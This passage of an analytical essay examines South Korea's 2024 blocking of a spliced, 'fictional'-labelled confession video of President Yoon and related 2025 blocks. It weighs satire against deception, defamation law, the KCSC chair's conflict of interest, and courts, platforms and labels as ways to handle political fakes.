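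The maker of the confession video could make much the same defence. His position would be stronger in one respect, because most of the confession is a general judgment on Yoon's record, while a slush fund is a specific crime that either happened or did not. But the YouTuber made his accusation in his own voice, whereas the maker presented his criticism as Yoon's own words, and a judge might see a fabricated confession as a sign of intent to disparage. The acquittal was also the decision of a single trial judge and does not bind other courts.

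The YouTuber still had to face an investigation and a trial before he was cleared of the charge. Partly for this reason, critics of the law want to abolish the crime rather than wait for courts to narrow it. In November 2023, the month the confession video first appeared, the UN Human Rights Committee recommended that South Korea decriminalise defamation. The committee monitors compliance with the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and its recommendations are not binding. According to Open Net, it also expressed concern about legal action against critics of the government or businesses, and about lawsuits by senior officials against the media. If parliament had followed this advice before February 2024, Yoon could still have sued the maker for damages, but the police could not have sought a warrant for defamation.

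## Satire or deception, and who should judge

### The government's case

On 23 February 2024, the day of the block, the presidential office rejected the view that the confession video was acceptable satire. Its spokesperson, Kim Soo-kyung, told reporters she was seriously concerned about news outlets that called the video satire or excused it because it was labelled "fictional". She called it "clearly a false manipulated video", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, and said it had to be eradicated because people were widely reposting edited versions without the label. She also asked all of society to help stop such videos from spreading before the April election. The Korea Times (2024) reports that she accused the outlets of going against "the calling of the press", which she saw as rooting out fake news.

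Her point about the label is the strongest part of the government's case. The maker put the word "fictional" in the title, which is not part of the video file. Anyone who downloads the clip and uploads it again writes a new title and may leave the word out, deliberately or carelessly. The next viewer then sees Yoon's real face and hears his real voice without the label. As long as the labelled post stays up, people can keep making unlabelled copies of it, so officials who remove only the copies will have to keep finding new ones.

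The election made delay harmful. The vote was 47 days away when the KCSC met, and a court ruling in the summer would have come too late to help anyone who had voted in April. The same reasoning would protect the opposition. A spliced confession by its leader would have been just as easy to make, and his party would presumably have wanted it removed before polling day.

Kim did not address what this argument would mean for satirists. Any satirical video can be reposted without its title. If that is reason enough to remove the original, satirists lose their protection because of what strangers do with their work.

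### The critics' case

Critics thought the video was clearly satire because it was labeled as fiction. In a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post, the National Union of Media Workers asked, "How can it be called anything other than satire" when its maker had said in advance that the confession was fictional?

The critics also thought the confession too implausible to fool anyone of average understanding. Article 21 Net's bilingual coalition report, *Press conference on Yoon Seok-yeol government's violation of freedom of expression* (2024), adds that a democracy should protect speech against a president and his government more strongly than other speech. The usual reason is that rulers have both the motive and the means to silence people who mock them. In this case, the police asked for the block and a commission dominated by the governing side approved it.

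Myungsook, an activist with the human rights group Baram, appealed to international law at the press conference outside police headquarters on 27 February. According to Open Net, she cited the UN Human Rights Committee's "General Comment No. 44" from 2011, but the committee's comment on freedom of opinion and expression from that year is No. 34. She was right that under the comment all public figures, including heads of state and government, are legitimate targets of criticism and political opposition. But the underlying treaty lets states restrict speech when necessary to protect reputations or public order, so the comment does not automatically protect a video that deceives people.

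Yoon Chang-hyun, the head of the media workers' union, quoted President Yoon himself as having said that satire is a citizen's right.

The timing of the block partly supports the union's accusation that the authorities used the word "deepfake" to justify removing ordinary satire. That day, the Korea Communications Commission met Google, Meta, Naver and Kakao to discuss deepfakes, and its deputy head, Lee Sang-in, spoke of "social disruption caused by deepfake disinformation". The police were also considering a charge under the new deepfake provision of the election law. The accusation fits the KCSC less well, since it could block the video whether or not it was a deepfake.

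The critics accepted fast removal in some cases. Oh Byoung-il, who runs the digital rights group Jinbonet, said at the same press conference that deepfake pornography needed an immediate response. He also wanted a serious discussion about which election deepfakes to regulate and which to protect. He objected to the removal and investigation of a simple parody.

On 1 April, nine days before the election, eight groups in Article 21 Net posted the blocked video on their own pages. Open Net published an accompanying statement signed by eleven organisations. The groups kept the "fictional" title and explained why they were sharing the clip, which made it very hard to mistake for a real speech. They also asked the platforms to judge the video by their own terms of service instead of following the KCSC's request.

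### What the maker meant and what viewers believed

Both sides tended to conflate what the maker intended, what a reasonable viewer would believe, and what people who saw an unlabelled copy actually believed. These can differ, since viewers may believe a video meant as satire or disbelieve one meant to deceive.

The evidence on intent mostly favours the maker. He called the video fake in its title, which someone trying to deceive viewers would not usually do. His work for a political party suggests that he may have wanted to hurt Yoon's side, but much satire is partisan.

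Whether a reasonable viewer would believe the video depends on which copy they saw. Someone who saw the original title was unlikely to mistake it for a real speech. In copies without the title, the main clue was the script. Presidents do not announce that they have ruined the country, especially just before an election, and if one did, every news programme would lead with it. That is a good clue for someone who watches all 46 seconds and thinks about them, but a weaker one for someone who hears a single sentence while scrolling. Implausibility was also an unreliable guide with Yoon. A clip of him declaring martial law would have looked like an absurd fake in February 2024, but he declared it that December.

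There is almost no evidence of what viewers of the unlabelled copies believed. Nobody seems to have published a survey, a view count or an interview with someone who thought the speech was real. The best evidence is the unlabelled TikTok copy that Lead Stories checked, which proves that people could come across the clip without a warning, but not that they believed it.

For the same fact-check, Lead Stories took a screenshot of the unlabelled copy on TikTok on 27 February, four days after the KCSC's decision, and reported that the block had made the original video untraceable. If South Korean users saw the same thing, the platforms had removed the labelled original and left up one of the copies that worried the presidential office. But TikTok may have hidden the copy only in South Korea.

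### The videos blocked in February 2025

A year later the KCSC applied the social disorder clause to two videos that are harder to judge. By then the National Assembly had impeached Yoon over his declaration of martial law, and he was in detention while the Constitutional Court decided whether to remove him. A video shown on 15 February 2025 at a rally in Gwangju supporting his impeachment superimposed the faces of Yoon and his wife, Kim Keon-hee, on other figures. The presidential office called it "a blatant insult to the head of state" that went "beyond mere mockery", according to The Asia Business Daily. YouTube had blocked videos of the couple by 17 February, and the KCSC held an emergency review the next day.

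Korean headlines collected in the OECD's *Deepfake Videos Defame South Korean President and First Lady* (2025) report that the commission blocked the two videos for "causing social confusion," that the rally video showed the couple in swimwear and underwear, and that the ruling party called it a sexual crime. Open Net describes the first blocked video as a satirical animation of the couple in jail and does not mention their clothes. This video was probably the rally video or a version of it.

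Article 21 Net maintained that this video was neither a deepfake nor misleading. The first claim is debatable, since deepfake technology is commonly used to put someone's face on another body. But probably no one would have mistaken an animation of the presidential couple in jail for news footage, even though Yoon really was in detention. The presidential office complained mainly of humiliation, which can hurt a person whether or not anyone is fooled. If the images were sexual, the critics would have reason to take that harm seriously, given what Oh had said about deepfake pornography, and the KCSC would have had a better reason for the block than social confusion.

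The second video is closer to the confession video. Its editor altered real footage so that Yoon seemed to declare himself a "monster destroying liberal democracy", and added fake scenes of him drinking beer and smoking. The KCSC blocked it even though, according to Open Net, it carried a disclaimer saying that it was AI-generated and not real. This undercuts the presidential office's 2024 argument, which stressed the danger of unlabeled copies. A defender of the block could answer that people can crop out a disclaimer, and that the country was tense while it waited for the court's ruling. But that February, South Korea had no national election scheduled, so the worry about misleading voters was much weaker.

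In March 2025, Article 21 Net accused the commission of "equating the president with the state" in the name of public order. That is a fair objection to using a social disorder clause against mockery of one man, but it does not apply to a complaint about the dignity of the president or his wife, who held no elected office.

### The KCSC's independence

Even a sensible rule about fakes must be applied by someone both sides can trust, and Ryu Hee-rim, the KCSC's chair, was poorly suited to that role. His accusers alleged that in September 2023 he got relatives and acquaintances to ask the commission to review broadcasts that cited a Newstapa interview damaging to Yoon. Whistleblowers reported him to the state anti-corruption commission that December. Ryu denied the allegation and demanded an investigation into how the complainants' personal details had leaked.

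In July 2025 the police cleared Ryu Heelim of obstructing the commission's work. They found no evidence that his alleged encouragement of complaints had caused the reviews, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Refer Whistleblower in Ryu Heelim Civil Complaint Allegation Case*. But they referred him to prosecutors on suspicion of breaking the conflict of interest law, Financial News reported. They also referred whistleblowers over the leak of personal data.

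The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its own findings on 4 February 2026. It counted 157 complaints from 65 people in September 2023. Six of the 65 were Ryu's relatives and five were acquaintances, some of whom had filed similar complaints at the same time. The auditors saw this as a sign of coordination but found no testimony or physical evidence to prove it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Audit Board on "Ryu Heelim Orchestrated Complaints" Allegation*. They concluded that Ryu had testified falsely to the National Assembly several times. They also found that he broke the conflict of interest law on 1 February 2024 by taking part in a decision on the complaints when he knew his son had filed one.

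That was three weeks before the commission blocked the confession video. The findings do not show that Ryu rigged that decision, which followed a police request and not a complaint from his family. But he ignored a basic rule of impartiality in another case related to the president in the same month that the commission he chaired decided whether a joke about the president was too dangerous for the public.

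Courts have also ruled against official sanctions from this period. In a ruling reported in October 2025, the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled a sanction imposed on the broadcaster CBS after a panellist discussed allegations that Kim Keon-hee had accepted a luxury handbag and was involved in stock manipulation. The Korea Communications Commission had issued a warning under the election broadcasting rules, then reduced it to a caution. The judges held that the remarks were criticism on a public matter, not a broadcast directly related to an election. They said officials should treat "freedom as the rule, prohibition as the exception" for political speech, according to The Asia Business Daily's *CBS Sanctioned for Reporting on Kim Keon-hee Luxury Handbag and Stock Manipulation*.

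This ruling only partly helps critics of the confession block. The CBS panellist spoke in their own name, so the court did not have to decide how to treat words falsely attributed to a president. But the judges objected to officials stretching an unclear category to cover ordinary political criticism, and Article 21 Net had made much the same objection to the use of "social disorder".

### Platforms, courts and labels

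Support for strict official control of political fakes extends beyond Yoon's camp. Before the June 2025 presidential election, the National Election Commission and KISO, a self-regulatory body for South Korean internet companies, jointly warned about deepfakes. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*, they said that an election deepfake breaks the law if there is even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding. Officials can act within days and approach every platform at once, which an individual victim cannot easily do, and people can challenge their decisions in court. But a standard this strict leaves very little room for satire, because some viewers will always mistake it for fact.

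Platforms can act as fast as the KCSC, and in February 2025 YouTube acted first, but that was not a clear example of a company applying its own rules. A Google Korea representative said that when someone complains under a local law such as defamation, the company removes content that may be illegal, regardless of YouTube's own policies. A government that controls the complaints can therefore influence what YouTube removes.

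Platforms' own rules might have allowed the confession video to stay up. In early 2024, Meta's policy on manipulated videos covered only those made with AI, a limit the company's Oversight Board criticised on 5 February in a case about an edited clip of Joe Biden. But a company can change such a policy whenever it likes, and it has commercial reasons to avoid trouble with a government. The Network Act amendment passed in December 2025 has revived the question of who should decide. According to International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025), critics say the amendment shifts the job of defining fake news from courts to platforms and regulators.

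Courts are the most independent of the alternatives, and both sides can present evidence before a judge decides, but they are usually too slow for a viral video. CBS waited well over a year for its ruling. In another case, over remarks guests made on a different CBS programme in January 2024, the regulator lost its appeal only in 2026, as The Asia Business Daily's *CBS 'Park Jae-hong's One Shot One Kill' Sanction Must Be Canceled* reports. Emergency injunctions are much faster. In January 2022, Kim Keon-hee asked a Seoul court to stop the broadcaster MBC from airing recordings of her phone calls, and the judges ruled within days, before the broadcast. An injunction is harder to use against an anonymous uploader and copies on several foreign platforms, but Yoon could at least have sought one.

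Labels would deal most directly with the problem Kim Soo-kyung described. A platform that finds an unlabelled copy can add a notice saying someone cut it together from a 2022 speech, and people can keep watching it as satire. A mistaken label also does less damage than a mistaken block, because viewers can still judge the video for themselves. But somebody has to find each copy first, and Lead Stories, one of Meta's fact-checking partners, was still documenting the TikTok copy five days after it appeared. Viewers who distrust the government would also have little reason to believe a notice it wrote.

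Video makers can help by putting the warning on the picture itself, where it is harder to lose than in a title. In July 2026 President Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's liberal successor, called for tougher rules on distributing deepfakes. He complained that people who remove or tamper with labels escape regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Ministry Work Reports* (2026). Acting against those people would be fairer to satirists than the 2024 block, which applied to the labelled original. But the labelling requirement he was discussing applies to AI content, so it might not cover a spliced video.
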